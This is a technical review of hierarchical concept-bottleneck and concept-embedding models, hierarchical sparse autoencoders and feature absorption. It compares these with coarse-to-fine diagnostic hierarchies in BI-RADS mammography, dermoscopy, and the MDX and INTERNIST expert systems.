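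The clustering condition requires all descendants of a category to lie in a cone around it, while the cones of sibling categories must not overlap. If $\theta_i$ is the half-angle of category $i$'s cone, every descendant $k$ and every pair of siblings $j$ and $j'$ must satisfy

$$\angle(a_i, a_k) \le \theta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \angle(a_j, a_{j'}) > \theta_j + \theta_{j'}$$

No category can then belong to two siblings, since its angles to them would have to add up to more than their cones allow. One way to make room for such cones is to divide the half-angles at each level by at least the number of children, and always by more than two. This is impractical for a large tree, since with 25 children per category and 14 levels, WordNet's maximum values, the lowest cones would be narrower than a billionth of a degree. However, the rule is sufficient but not necessary, and most branches in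 CLIP's vectors for ImageNet were compact and well separated.

The orthogonality condition requires the step from parent to child to be at right angles to the parent:

$$(a_{\text{child}} - a_{\text{parent}})\cdot a_{\text{parent}} = 0$$

Making a concept more specific then leaves the broad component unchanged. The children must also be evenly spaced around a common centre, like the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three children, a tetrahedron for four). A tree with $L$ levels and $b$ children per category needs at least $L + b - 1$ dimensions to meet these requirements. For WordNet that is 38 dimensions, far below CLIP's 768.

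Nguyen and colleagues found that the steps from parent to child concepts in CLIP's vectors were close to perpendicular to the parents, while random pairings were not. This is partly because they defined each parent as the average of its children, which makes the steps to the children add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. The individual products could still be large if positive and negative values cancelled out.

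### How the search chooses a path

The search adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for describing a signal with few components. The standard version compares the image's vector with every available component and selects the one with the highest absolute cosine similarity. It then recalculates the weights of all selected components, subtracts their weighted sum from the image's vector and repeats with the remainder. This version doesn't use the tree, so it can select "truck minus vehicle" without having selected "vehicle".

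HCEP selects only from the children of the category it has just reached. Suppose the search has selected "animal" and "mammal", and the remainder has a similarity of 0.62 to "truck minus vehicle" and 0.58 to "cat minus mammal". The standard method would select "truck". HCEP excludes "truck" because it is not a child of "mammal", and selects "cat" if no other mammal scores higher.

HCEP keeps several partial paths at once, a technique known as beam search, because an early mistake would carry down to every later level. At each level, it extends every path with its best-matching children, then keeps the paths that leave the smallest remainders. Widening the beam from one path to 32 made the recovered ImageNet paths more accurate and took only modestly more time.

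Nguyen and colleagues also prove that restricting the candidates can help. The standard method is guaranteed to find the right components if no wrong one can be imitated too easily by a combination of the right ones, and this condition is easier to meet with fewer candidates. But the proof assumes that the true path is still among the candidates, so it doesn't apply once the search has excluded that path.

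The algorithm as printed also can't reliably choose between siblings when a category has only two children. Because the parent is the average of the two, the steps from it to each child are exact opposites, so they have the same absolute similarity to any remainder. The search may pick the wrong sibling and give it a negative weight, which fits the image equally well. The final classifier can still use the sign to predict the right class, but the path would contain the wrong animal.

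HCEP has no gates, but it still imposes a hard constraint. Every result is a single path from the root, so a specific category never appears without its parents. As a result, the model can't describe two branches at once. A photograph of a dog beside a truck gets a path to one or the other, and a mammogram with both a mass and separate calcifications would have the same problem. The method also assumes that the image belongs to some class at the bottom of the tree, though a large remainder can indicate that no class fits.

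### Learned rules between concepts

In the three models so far, people or language models supply the class hierarchy or the concept names, and the connections come from training or geometry. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, let a model learn explicit rules between concepts instead. Their Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR) predicts a few source concepts directly from the image. It derives each of the others from its parent concepts, using a small set of learned rules:

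$$P(\text{concept}) = \sum_k P(\text{rule } k \text{ selected}) \times [\text{rule } k \text{ is true}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the rule holds for the parents' values and 0 if it doesn't. A neural network selects the rule using the parents and additional information from the image. A user can therefore read the rule but not the reason for its selection. To prevent circular rules, the model learns to rank the concepts and allows each one to depend only on those ranked above it.

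This order need not run from broad to specific. For the bird photographs, H-CMR learned the rule that a throat is black if it is not yellow. These two concepts are equally specific and exclude each other, so "hierarchical" here refers to the order of calculation. Debot and colleagues also stress that the graph shows how the model reasons and is not meant to show what causes what.

Experts can still build a gate into H-CMR. During training, they can forbid one concept from being another's parent or require a concept to appear in a particular rule. If they required "mass" in every rule for "spiculated margin", those rules would be false whenever the model predicted no mass, and the margin's probability would be zero. Because the rules are explicit, standard verification software could also check whether a trained model always satisfies such a constraint.

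### What each mechanism guarantees

The table compares how the five models treat a fine concept whose parent is inactive.

| Model | Link between levels | Can a fine concept be active without its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| CF-CBM | Mask | No |
| HIL-CBM | Training losses | Yes, since its concepts have no recorded parents |
| HypCBM | Cones around concepts | Yes, but less often than in a flat model |
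| HCEP | Search limited to children | No |
| H-CMR | Learned rules | Yes, unless every rule requires the parent |

The differences matter most when the evidence is weak for the parent and strong for the child, as with the earlier scores of 0.3 for "mass" and 0.9 for "spiculated margin". A mask removes "spiculated margin". HIL-CBM's losses act only during training, so its two levels would output their scores for a new image without further correction. HypCBM would test the image against each cone separately and might output a margin without a mass. A radiologist would at least see the contradiction, which a mask would hide.

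HCEP could resolve the conflict in favour of the child. Suppose its tree had "spiculated mass" under "mass", and "mass" was only the second-best match at the top level. With a beam of two or more, the search would keep "mass", and a close match to "spiculated mass" could then make that path the best overall. Fine evidence cannot restore a parent this way in CF-CBM at test time. With a beam of one, HCEP would discard "mass" at the first step and never score "spiculated mass".

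A narrow path may also reduce leakage, in which concept values carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with what the concepts mean. *Concept Flow Models* proves that a flat model can predict accurately even from random concepts if it has enough of them, and that a tree in which each fork uses its own concepts needs that number multiplied by the number of forks. The result doesn't extend to HIL-CBM or HypCBM, because their classifiers can draw on a whole list of concepts at once.

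## Where do fine concepts come from when only coarse ones are labelled?

Fine labels take a lot of work because somebody has to check every training image for every detail. An annotator answers one question to record whether a picture contains vegetables, but five to record which of five vegetables are in it. Most of the models described so far avoid this work by taking their fine concepts from a language model or from existing annotations. Hill and colleagues start with only coarse labels and look for finer distinctions that a network learned during training. Their method, Concept Splitting, requires a model that stores more about each concept than a single score.

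### A vector for each concept

In an ordinary CBM, "contains vegetables" is one number. A picture of onions and a picture of carrots might both get 0.95, with nothing to distinguish them. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the number with a vector, mainly to improve accuracy, because single numbers lose information the task requires when the labelled concepts are incomplete.

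A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept, a positive one, $c^+$, that represents its presence and a negative one, $c^-$, that represents its absence. A scoring function uses both to estimate the probability $p$ that the concept is present, and the model then mixes the vectors accordingly:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

A linear layer predicts the answer from the mixed vectors of all the concepts. A user who knows that a concept is present sets $p$ to 1, which leaves only the positive vector. Training replaces a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values to make such corrections effective.

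The vectors contain information beyond their labels. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two large groups, with smaller groups of the same species inside them. They also trained a CEM on 28 of 112 bird attributes, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a model that had the same extra capacity but didn't assign it to particular concepts.

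This additional content is leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), CEMs rely heavily on it and are more accurate when their vectors encode more about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign. Concept labels are rarely complete, and without leakage a model with incomplete concepts may be neither accurate nor easy to correct.

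Concept Splitting can't work without leakage, because a vector that encoded only whether vegetables were present couldn't be used to tell which ones. But leaked information doesn't have to describe a kind or attribute of the concept. The smaller groups within "has white wings" correspond to species, so a search among them might find "albatross" instead of a type of white wing.

### Turning features into labels

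Concept Splitting searches the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few entries in a large dictionary. An encoder $E$ calculates a strength for every entry, or feature. The network keeps the strongest features, sets the rest to zero and adds up the directions that a decoder $D$ assigns to those that remain:

$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(E(x-b)) + b$$

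Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $b$ a learned offset. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and requires no labels. If many vectors contain some information about onions, a feature for onions is an efficient way to reconstruct them.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a CEM on the coarse labels, run it on the training images and store each concept's mixed vector and probability.
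2. For each concept, separate the vectors with a probability above 0.5 from the others.
3. Train one sparse autoencoder on each group. Features from the first group become positive sub-concepts, which occur only when the parent is present, and features from the second become negative ones.
4. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no label. Images that activate it above a threshold get a "yes". All others, including every image in the opposite group, get a "no".
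5. Train a new model on the coarse labels and the discovered fine ones.

The second step works like a hard gate on the labels, using the CEM's predictions rather than the true coarse labels. If the CEM fails to detect the vegetables in a picture, that picture enters the final training as an example without onions.

Each image in one of the test datasets shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the task is to add them. The coarse labels record only whether each digit is greater than 3. Concept Splitting still found a feature that was active when the top digit was a 6. The task probably helped, since a model can't add the digits correctly without distinguishing a 6 from a 5. Training does less to preserve a fine distinction in the vectors when the answer doesn't depend on it.

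Each autoencoder has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active on average, but the CEM's vectors contain only 16 numbers. Seventeen well-chosen directions can rebuild any such vector exactly. The sparsity limit therefore does little to make the features meaningful, and someone has to search up to 24,576 features per concept for the useful ones.

In most of the experiments, Hill and colleagues did this with fine labels that they had withheld from the CEM. Before training the final model, they discarded any feature that didn't match a withheld concept with a ROC-AUC above 0.7. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no labels, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. A feature that detects only half of the onion images would therefore pass if it wrongly marked 5% of the images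 without onion.

A user without fine labels would have to look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and decide what the feature means. Hill and colleagues had no withheld labels for ImageNet, so they used CLIP to name each feature with one of 20,000 common English words and kept the features they had selected for a user study.

On test images from the other datasets, the final model predicted the discovered concepts with an average ROC-AUC ranging from 0.85 for birds to 0.93 for digits and simple shapes. Concept Splitting added little for birds, where the same architecture without the discovered labels already reached 0.81, but much more for animal photographs, where the score rose from 0.73 to 0.88. These averages exclude any withheld concept that no feature matched.

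The quality of the vectors seems to limit the results more than the autoencoder does. Replacing the digit vectors with artificial ones that had a separate entry for each digit raised the score from 0.93 to 1.00.

An alternative method, clustering, assigns each image to exactly one sub-concept. It worked better for birds (0.90 instead of 0.85) but slightly worse for PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-generated kitchen scenes (0.86 instead of 0.88). This is probably because a bird's wing usually has one main colour, whereas a kitchen can contain onions and carrots at once. But the clustering version also combined two CEMs and matched its results to the withheld labels differently, so other explanations are possible.

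### How a HiCEM connects parents and children

The new model in the fifth step is a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM). It first computes preliminary positive and negative vectors for each parent. It uses the positive one to compute a vector and a probability for every positive child, then adds up the child vectors, weighted by their probabilities, to get the parent's final positive vector. It computes the final negative vector the same way from the negative children.

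Information also flows from the children to the parent, because the parent's probability depends on its most likely children. If $p^+$ is the highest probability among the positive children and $p^-$ the highest among the negative ones, the parent's probability is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + 1 - p^-\right)$$

Suppose the strongest positive child of "contains vegetables" is "contains onions" at 0.9, and the strongest negative child is "contains only fruit" at 0.2. The positive child gives a probability of 0.9 for the parent, and the negative child gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.85.

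The formula puts a parent above 0.5 exactly when its strongest positive child has a higher probability than its strongest negative child. A child with a high probability can therefore raise its parent's probability, which is impossible in CF-CBM at test time. If "spiculated margin" has a probability of 0.9, the probability of "mass" cannot fall below 0.45, however probable its negative children are.

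In the other direction, the parent acts as a soft gate. Each positive child's vector is weighted by the child's probability times the parent's, and each negative child's by its probability times one minus the parent's. In the vegetable example, the weight is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77 for onions and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 for "contains only fruit". This doesn't guarantee that parent and child agree. If the strongest positive child had a probability of 0.6 and the strongest negative one 0.9, the parent's would be 0.35. With a cutoff of 0.5, the positive child would be active but its parent would not.

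The formula also assumes that a parent concept can be present only if one of its known children is. This is true of the digits, since any digit above 3 in that dataset is a 4, 5 or 6. It was largely true in the other tests with withheld labels because Hill and colleagues created the coarse concepts by merging fine ones. "Patterned", for example, covered animals with patches, spots or stripes.

Outside such tests, the list of sub-concepts will often be incomplete. Suppose a kitchen's only vegetable is a leek, and the model has no sub-concept for leeks. If the strongest positive and negative sub-concepts both score 0.1, "contains vegetables" gets a probability of only 0.5. Training on such images could also teach the model to mistake leeks for onions, because a higher onion score would bring the prediction for "contains vegetables" closer to its correct label.

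### Deeper hierarchies

Deep-HiCEM, which Hill and colleagues introduced in *Digging Deeper* in March 2026, removes this assumption. It calculates a parent concept's probability from the parent's own preliminary vectors, as a CEM does, so a leek can count as a vegetable without matching any child concept. The disadvantage is that a confident prediction of a child concept no longer raises its parent's probability at test time.

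Each child in a Deep-HiCEM has its own positive and negative vectors and can have children, to any depth. A compression layer combines the children's vectors into one fixed-length vector for the parent. The additional level comes from the hard-gated autoencoder mentioned earlier, with 4,096 top-level features and 512 sub-features for each.

They tested it on new kitchen scenes in which "fruit" contained "apple" and "apple" contained varieties such as "red apple". The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, and most varieties had a matching feature. None of the other datasets had labels at the third level, so the evidence for that level comes from 13 varieties of apple, potato and pepper in synthetic images.

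### Gates inside sparse autoencoders

The gated autoencoder is based on research into language models, where ordinary sparse autoencoders often lose the parent concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names. If another feature detects only "Lily", activating both for that name uses up two of the few features that can be active at once. Training may therefore turn the general feature into "female names except Lily". This problem is called feature absorption, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a parent feature failing to activate on part of its child concept. This produces the same contradiction as in a flat CBM, where the child is active but the parent is not.

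Sparsity can also eliminate the children. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, who call this absorption too, calculate when it happens in a simplified model. Suppose $k$ children are active, each differs from their shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and every active feature adds a penalty $\lambda$. Representing each child separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ for one feature plus $k\alpha^2$ for the lost detail. The shared direction is cheaper when

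$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 0.5 for two children and 0.375 for three. Halving $\alpha$ divides these limits by four, so the autoencoder loses subtle distinctions first.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, addressed absorption by attaching a small autoencoder to each top-level feature:

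$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(P_j x) \right)$$

The sum covers only the $k$ strongest top-level features, each with a strength $z_j$ and a direction $d_j$. For each feature, $P_j$ projects the input into a space of four or eight dimensions, the small autoencoder keeps the strongest of its 16 or 64 sub-features, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The sum then represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs, much like the sums in HCEP. If "dog" is not among the top $k$, its small autoencoder doesn't run, which also saves computation.

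The researchers trained this system on a billion internal vectors from Gemma 2-2B, a small Google language model, as it processed Wikipedia articles. The system rebuilt the vectors more accurately than a flat autoencoder and showed less absorption in a test where one feature should be enough to identify a word's first letter. Its features for a sentence and its translation were also more similar. On average, the eight strongest features for English and French differed by 8.4 out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the flat autoencoder.

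Only some of the relations it learned would justify a gate. "US airport" under "airports" would, but "engagement" under "marriage" would not, because an engagement doesn't presuppose a marriage. "Stanford" appeared under "Bay Area", which relates a place to its region. Training rewards pairs that help rebuild the vectors, whether or not the parent is logically necessary.

Researchers often identify parent features by activation coverage, the share of a child's activations during which the parent is also active. This is the same calculation as hierarchical consistency. Cao and colleagues found that it can pair features with no sensible relation. In one of their autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an older language model, a feature for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" had perfect coverage of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it was weakly active on those words. In another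 autoencoder, a feature with no discernible meaning was active on 20% of all word pieces and qualified as the parent of many specific features. A hard gate guarantees perfect coverage, so coverage can't show whether a gated pair belongs together.

They therefore added a second condition. A linear classifier learns to recognise the child concept in the language model's vectors, which gives a reference direction $d^*$. Both features must point in a similar direction:

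$$S = \min\left(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\right)$$

The time feature fails as a parent of the political one because their directions have little in common. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE combines a hard gate with a training loss that encourages parent and child directions to align. It found many more valid pairs than Matryoshka SAEs, which encourage general and specific features without a gate. The two were about equally good at avoiding absorption. Some of Tree SAE's pairs still violated the second condition. Hill and colleagues include no such condition in their gated autoencoder and rely on withheld labels to filter out bad pairs.

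The hard gate also left Tree SAE with many features that never activated, even though training periodically moved inactive children to more active parents. Cao and colleagues suggest a soft gate instead. One possible rule, from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average. If "dog" is active at half its average strength, each breed's strength is halved too. An inactive parent still sets its children to zero.

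### Language models and WordNet as alternatives

Concept Splitting can find distinctions that have no name, but the user has to interpret them. Language models and WordNet supply names from the start and make different errors.

| Source of fine concepts or hierarchy | Work left for people | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Labelling every detail | Missing concepts |
| Language model | Checking the suggestions | Concepts that are invisible or that CLIP can't recognise |
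| WordNet | Choosing suitable categories | Missing attributes, and labels that fit the class but not the image |
| Concept Splitting | Labelling coarse concepts and interpreting features | Features with no clear meaning or that merely reveal the answer |

Espinosa Zarlenga says that dependence on CLIP is a general weakness of methods like LF-CBM in specialised fields, and that these methods can use only concepts that people can express in words. They also tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete.

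Hill and colleagues compared the concepts found by Concept Splitting with those of LF-CBM. For birds, a language model suggested concepts for LF-CBM, and they matched 27 of these to existing labels by hand. LF-CBM predicted them with an average ROC-AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for Concept Splitting. For simple shapes and animals, they gave LF-CBM the names of the labelled concepts instead, and it scored 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.93 and 0.88 for Concept Splitting. Since those names were correct, the gap probably comes more from CLIP's difficulty in recognising the concepts than from poor suggestions by a language model. Concept Splitting also had the advantage of coarse labels for training and fine labels for choosing its features.

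WordNet is more reliable for relations such as "a corgi is a dog". Zhang and colleagues use it to check sparse autoencoders by comparing feature directions in real WordNet families with those in families of randomly chosen siblings. But WordNet describes words, so it can't show what a particular picture contains. Hill and colleagues gave every ImageNet image the broad categories of its class, drawn from a set of 55 that includes "plant", "tool" and "vehicle". A photograph from the corgi class that also shows a car would therefore be labelled as having no vehicle. A CEM that learned this label well would place the photograph in the group without vehicles, and Concept Splitting would then label it as an example without a car.

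## Why does clinical diagnosis suit coarse-to-fine concepts?

Medicine already has expert-made hierarchies of the kind that Concept Splitting tries to discover. Reporting standards in radiology and dermatology list broad findings, the details that belong under each and sometimes the order in which to check them. Unlike WordNet, they describe what a doctor can see in an image. But a prescribed order does not always justify a gate, since checking the broad finding first sometimes only saves time.

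### A mammogram as a decision tree

Radiologists describe breast images in the vocabulary of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The current edition's definitions, as set out in the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), amount to a decision tree. Suppose a radiologist notices a dense white patch on a mammogram:

1. Does the patch appear in two projections, or on consecutive slices of a tomosynthesis scan, which images the breast in layers? If it appears in only one projection, it is an "asymmetry", often just normal tissue that overlaps in the picture.
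2. Does its outline bulge outward, at least in part, and is it denser at the centre than at the edge? If so, it is a mass. If the outline curves inward, it is probably a "focal asymmetry".
3. If it is a mass, which shape fits best (oval, lobulated, round or irregular), which margin (circumscribed, obscured, indistinct or spiculated) and which density (fat-containing, low, equal or high)?
4. How likely is cancer? The radiologist chooses a category, from 1 (essentially 0%) to 5 (at least 95%).

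The radiologist skips the third step for an asymmetry. This gate is logically sound because the form defines a spiculated margin by lines "radiating from the mass", so the term applies only to masses. The form has no formula for going from the third step to the fourth, but *A Short Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System-Based Description for Classification* gives two typical combinations. A round, circumscribed mass of low density might be in category 2 or 3, and a lobular, spiculated mass of high density might be in category 4 or 5.

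A flat model that scored the twelve descriptors separately could assign an image without a mass any of 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of descriptors. The gate turns every descriptor off, which leaves only one combination. When there is a mass, the gate no longer helps, but requiring one shape, one margin and one density reduces the 4,096 combinations to 64. CF-CBM's mask provides the gate but not this second rule, so its output could include a margin that is both circumscribed and spiculated.

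The hierarchy also clarifies what words mean. "Round" describes a shape when it is listed under masses and a type of harmless calcification (a calcium deposit) when it is listed under calcifications. CF-CBM uses only the word, so it would give both the same score.

Some findings need a different rule. The form lists skin retraction and nipple retraction as features that can appear with or without a mass, so a gate that required a mass would miss real findings. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, counts as a separate finding only if no definite mass is visible. This resembles HiCEM's negative sub-concepts. But distortion can also accompany a mass as a secondary finding, so a model would need a different concept for each case.

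BI-RADS applies its gates to individual findings, whereas a simple CBM has one set of concepts per image. If a breast contains a harmless oval mass, the concept "mass" opens the gate for the whole image. Unrelated radiating lines elsewhere in the breast could then activate "spiculated margin". To follow BI-RADS properly, a model would have to locate each mass and describe it separately.

The hierarchy also changes between editions. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* gives the example of a 12-millimetre mass with a wavy outline. Under the 2013 edition, a radiologist would call its shape oval and its margin microlobulated, which is suspicious enough for a biopsy. The new edition has no microlobulated margin, so the radiologist would call the shape "lobulated" and the margin either circumscribed or indistinct. A model trained on the old labels would need new fine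 labels for this mass, but the coarse label would stay the same.

Coarse concepts sometimes need revision too. The list of changes for the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) includes a new ultrasound finding, the "non-mass lesion", which is three-dimensional and distinct from normal tissue but has no specific shape. Such a lesion fits poorly in a concept tree that classifies every solid-looking abnormality as a mass with a shape.

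### Dermoscopy gates the meaning of a finding

Dermatologists examine moles and other skin lesions through a magnifying instrument, a technique called dermoscopy. Their two-step algorithm dates from a consensus meeting in the early 2000s and was revised in 2010, according to *Vascular Diameter as Clue for the Diagnosis of Clinically and/or Dermoscopically Equivocal*. The first step is to determine whether a pigmented lesion is melanocytic, meaning it arises from pigment-producing cells. If it is, the second step is to apply criteria that separate melanoma from harmless moles.

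*Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* describes the seven-point checklist, one method for the second step. The checklist assigns two points each to an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical vascular pattern, and one point each to irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs of regression.

Despite the resemblance, this differs from the gate in BI-RADS because a blue-whitish veil is a colour on the skin, and its definition does not require pigment-producing cells. An alternative algorithm, "chaos and clues", skips the step of deciding whether a lesion is melanocytic and uses one list of clues for all pigmented lesions. As *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions* explains, these clues, which include grey or blue structures, also help to detect pigmented basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. A model that switched off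 such findings whenever a lesion was not melanocytic would discard evidence of other cancers. It would be safer to keep the findings and let the coarse concept change how much they count towards each diagnosis.

The two-step algorithm is also less top-down than its name suggests, because the answer to its coarse question depends on fine details. To decide whether a lesion is melanocytic, doctors look for specific signs of other conditions, such as basal cell carcinoma or angioma (a growth of blood vessels). *Clinical and Dermoscopic Patterns of Basal Cell Carcinoma and Its Mimickers* warns that the usual signs of these conditions differ in patients with darker skin, which may make the algorithm less accurate for them.

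*Dermoscopy Clues in Pigmented Bowen's Disease* describes a lesion that didn't fit the diagnostic tree. A 43-year-old woman had a pigmented patch on her forearm that met no criteria for a melanocytic lesion, seborrhoeic keratosis or basal cell carcinoma. Its irregular dotted vessels and remnants of pigment led her doctors to consider melanoma. The biopsy showed pigmented Bowen's disease, an early form of squamous cell carcinoma. One case can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the risk of using a tree with few branches.

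### How physicians search for findings

Gates in a reporting standard show how doctors describe findings, but not how they reach a diagnosis. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, quotes two groups of researchers who studied physicians working through cases in the 1970s. One group, Kassirer and Gorry, recorded experienced physicians taking the history of a simulated patient. The physicians formed one or more working hypotheses after learning only a few facts, then used those hypotheses to decide which further features to look for.

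Elstein and colleagues found the same pattern. They argued that early hypotheses turn an open question (what is the patient's illness?) into closed ones (is it X, Y or Z?), which take less memory and are easier to answer. Experienced physicians' first hypotheses were likely to include at least some correct ones. Feltovich and colleagues later suggested that experts and novices differ largely in how they form this initial set.

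A hypothesis can also change what a finding means. Pople's example is hepatitis B surface antigen, a viral protein in the blood. Many healthy people carry the virus, so the protein alone doesn't imply disease. But in a patient with serious liver disease, it may identify the cause.

These studies support a top-down search, but they are weaker evidence for a search from broad to specific. The physicians in Kassirer and Gorry's study could start with a disease, a bodily state or a complication. A doctor who thinks of a gallstone in the first minute uses that hypothesis to direct the search without first establishing "liver or bile duct disease". Physicians also consider several hypotheses at once and can drop them later, which is closer to HCEP's beam search than to a hard gate. Settling on one too early is called premature closure.

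### MDX calls a specialist only if its group is established

MDX, a diagnostic program from Ohio State University, did search from broad to specific. Its domain was cholestasis, a syndrome of impaired bile flow that covers many liver diseases, according to Chandrasekaran, Mittal and Smith, in *MDX and Related Medical Decision-Making Systems*. Each disease group, disease or cause had its own module, a "specialist", with rules written by people. One rule, for instance, suggested cholestasis if a patient had itching and bilirubin in the urine. (Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that the liver normally clears from the blood.)

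The program's strategy was "establish-refine". A specialist first checks whether the evidence supports its own disease group. If so, it calls the specialists below it, which each do the same. *Control Issues in Classificatory Diagnosis* (Sticklen, Chandrasekaran and Josephson) illustrates this with a patient who has cholestatic liver disease. The top specialist, "Internist", establishes that the patient is ill and calls "Heart", "Liver" and the others. Only "Liver" has enough supporting evidence, so the program never considers individual heart diseases. "Liver" then calls "Cholestasis", which also has enough supporting evidence.

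MDX uses a hard gate, which is justified because a patient without any liver disease can't have cirrhosis. The gate also saves computation, because MDX doesn't run the rules below a rejected specialist. CF-CBM, by contrast, computes all its fine concepts first and then masks some of them.

MDX could also suspend a disease group, leaving it neither open nor closed, when the evidence was too weak to establish or reject it. Sticklen and colleagues proposed returning to suspended groups when the accepted diagnoses left some findings unexplained, and opening only the groups that could explain those findings. Fine evidence could then reopen a gate, which it cannot do in CF-CBM.

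A highly specific finding could suggest a disease several levels further down the hierarchy, but the rules for that disease might assume that its parent had already been established. The original MDX therefore required every specialist on the path to be established first, so the finding could guide the search but couldn't let it skip levels.

MDX as built was much smaller than these examples. Its top specialist could only pass a case to "Cholestasis" or reject it (Gomez and Chandrasekaran, 1981, *Knowledge Organization and Distribution for Medical Diagnosis*). Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested MDX on cases from journals and hospital records, but they gave no success rate in their short description. MDX therefore shows that doctors' knowledge can be organised around gates, but not that the gates improved diagnosis.

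### INTERNIST had a hierarchy but hardly used it

INTERNIST-I, which Pople and his colleagues developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered internal medicine as a whole, with more than 500 diseases and 3,500 findings. It started from the findings, linking each one to every disease that could cause it, with a weight from 0 to 5. A disease gained points for the findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that were absent.

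The program then grouped the best-scoring disease with its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. With five or more candidates, INTERNIST asked questions that might rule some out. With two to four, it tried to distinguish between the top two, and with one, it looked for findings to confirm it. After each round, it rescored all the diseases and could switch to a different group.

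INTERNIST also had a tree of disease categories, which Gomez and Chandrasekaran considered essential to its strategy. Pople reports that this tree was "not effectively used" to focus the diagnosis, and explains why using cholestasis, the syndrome that MDX used as its gate. INTERNIST's cholestasis category contained only diseases whose main feature was impaired bile flow. Alcoholic hepatitis can also impair bile flow, but INTERNIST listed it under inflammation of the liver cells. If the program had established cholestasis and then searched only that category, it would have missed alcoholic hepatitis.

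The problem arose because INTERNIST allowed each disease only one place in the tree. MDX permitted copies, so "Stone", for example, appeared both as a direct cause of cholestasis and under cholangitis, an inflammation of the bile ducts, with partly different rules. Copies keep the gates usable, but developers have to write and maintain each one separately.

INTERNIST's method had an advantage when evidence was incomplete. Sherman compared its decision rule with that of another program, PIP, on 35 cases of birth defects. PIP accepted a diagnosis when its score passed a fixed threshold, while INTERNIST accepted one when its score was far enough ahead of the runner-up's. As Pople reports, the INTERNIST rule found the correct syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in one. The PIP rule found it in 30, but also reached two wrong conclusions and failed to reach any in four cases. The difference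 was not statistically significant, but it suggests a possible weakness of gates like CF-CBM's, which compare each coarse concept with a fixed cutoff instead of with competing concepts.

INTERNIST also lacked a necessary gate. Its profile of portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that leads to the liver) included both swollen veins in the oesophagus and vomiting blood, but portal hypertension explains the vomiting only if the patient has the swollen veins. Because the profile didn't include this condition, the program could attribute the vomiting to portal hypertension in a patient without swollen veins and stop looking for another cause, such as an ulcer. A mask that deleted "vomiting blood" for such patients would be just as wrong, because they did vomit blood. The gate should apply to the link between the finding and the disease.

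### Where diseases do not form a tree

Coarse-to-fine diagnosis can handle patients with several diseases if the diseases are independent. Unlike HCEP, MDX could open two branches at once to establish both a heart valve disease and cholestasis. Diagnosis becomes harder when the diseases affect the same measurement.

Sticklen and colleagues describe a patient with 9 milligrams of bilirubin per decilitre of blood. Cholestasis alone could explain this value. Cardiac cirrhosis, which is liver damage caused by heart disease, typically explains up to 3 milligrams, so the program's cirrhosis specialist would rate the diagnosis as only "possible". If the patient has both diseases, cirrhosis might account for 3 milligrams and cholestasis for 6. When the program re-evaluates cirrhosis with a value of 3, the rating rises to "likely". A gate that required "likely" on the first pass would have excluded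 a disease that the patient had.

Two diseases can also cancel each other's signs. A bone infection typically raises the number of blood platelets, while gram-negative sepsis, a bacterial infection of the blood, lowers it, so a patient with both may have a normal count. In a CBM, "high platelet count" and "low platelet count" would then both be correctly inactive, and a gate that required either one would exclude a disease the patient has. Sticklen and colleagues suggest that specialists should report expected findings that are missing, so that a higher-level specialist can look for such combinations.

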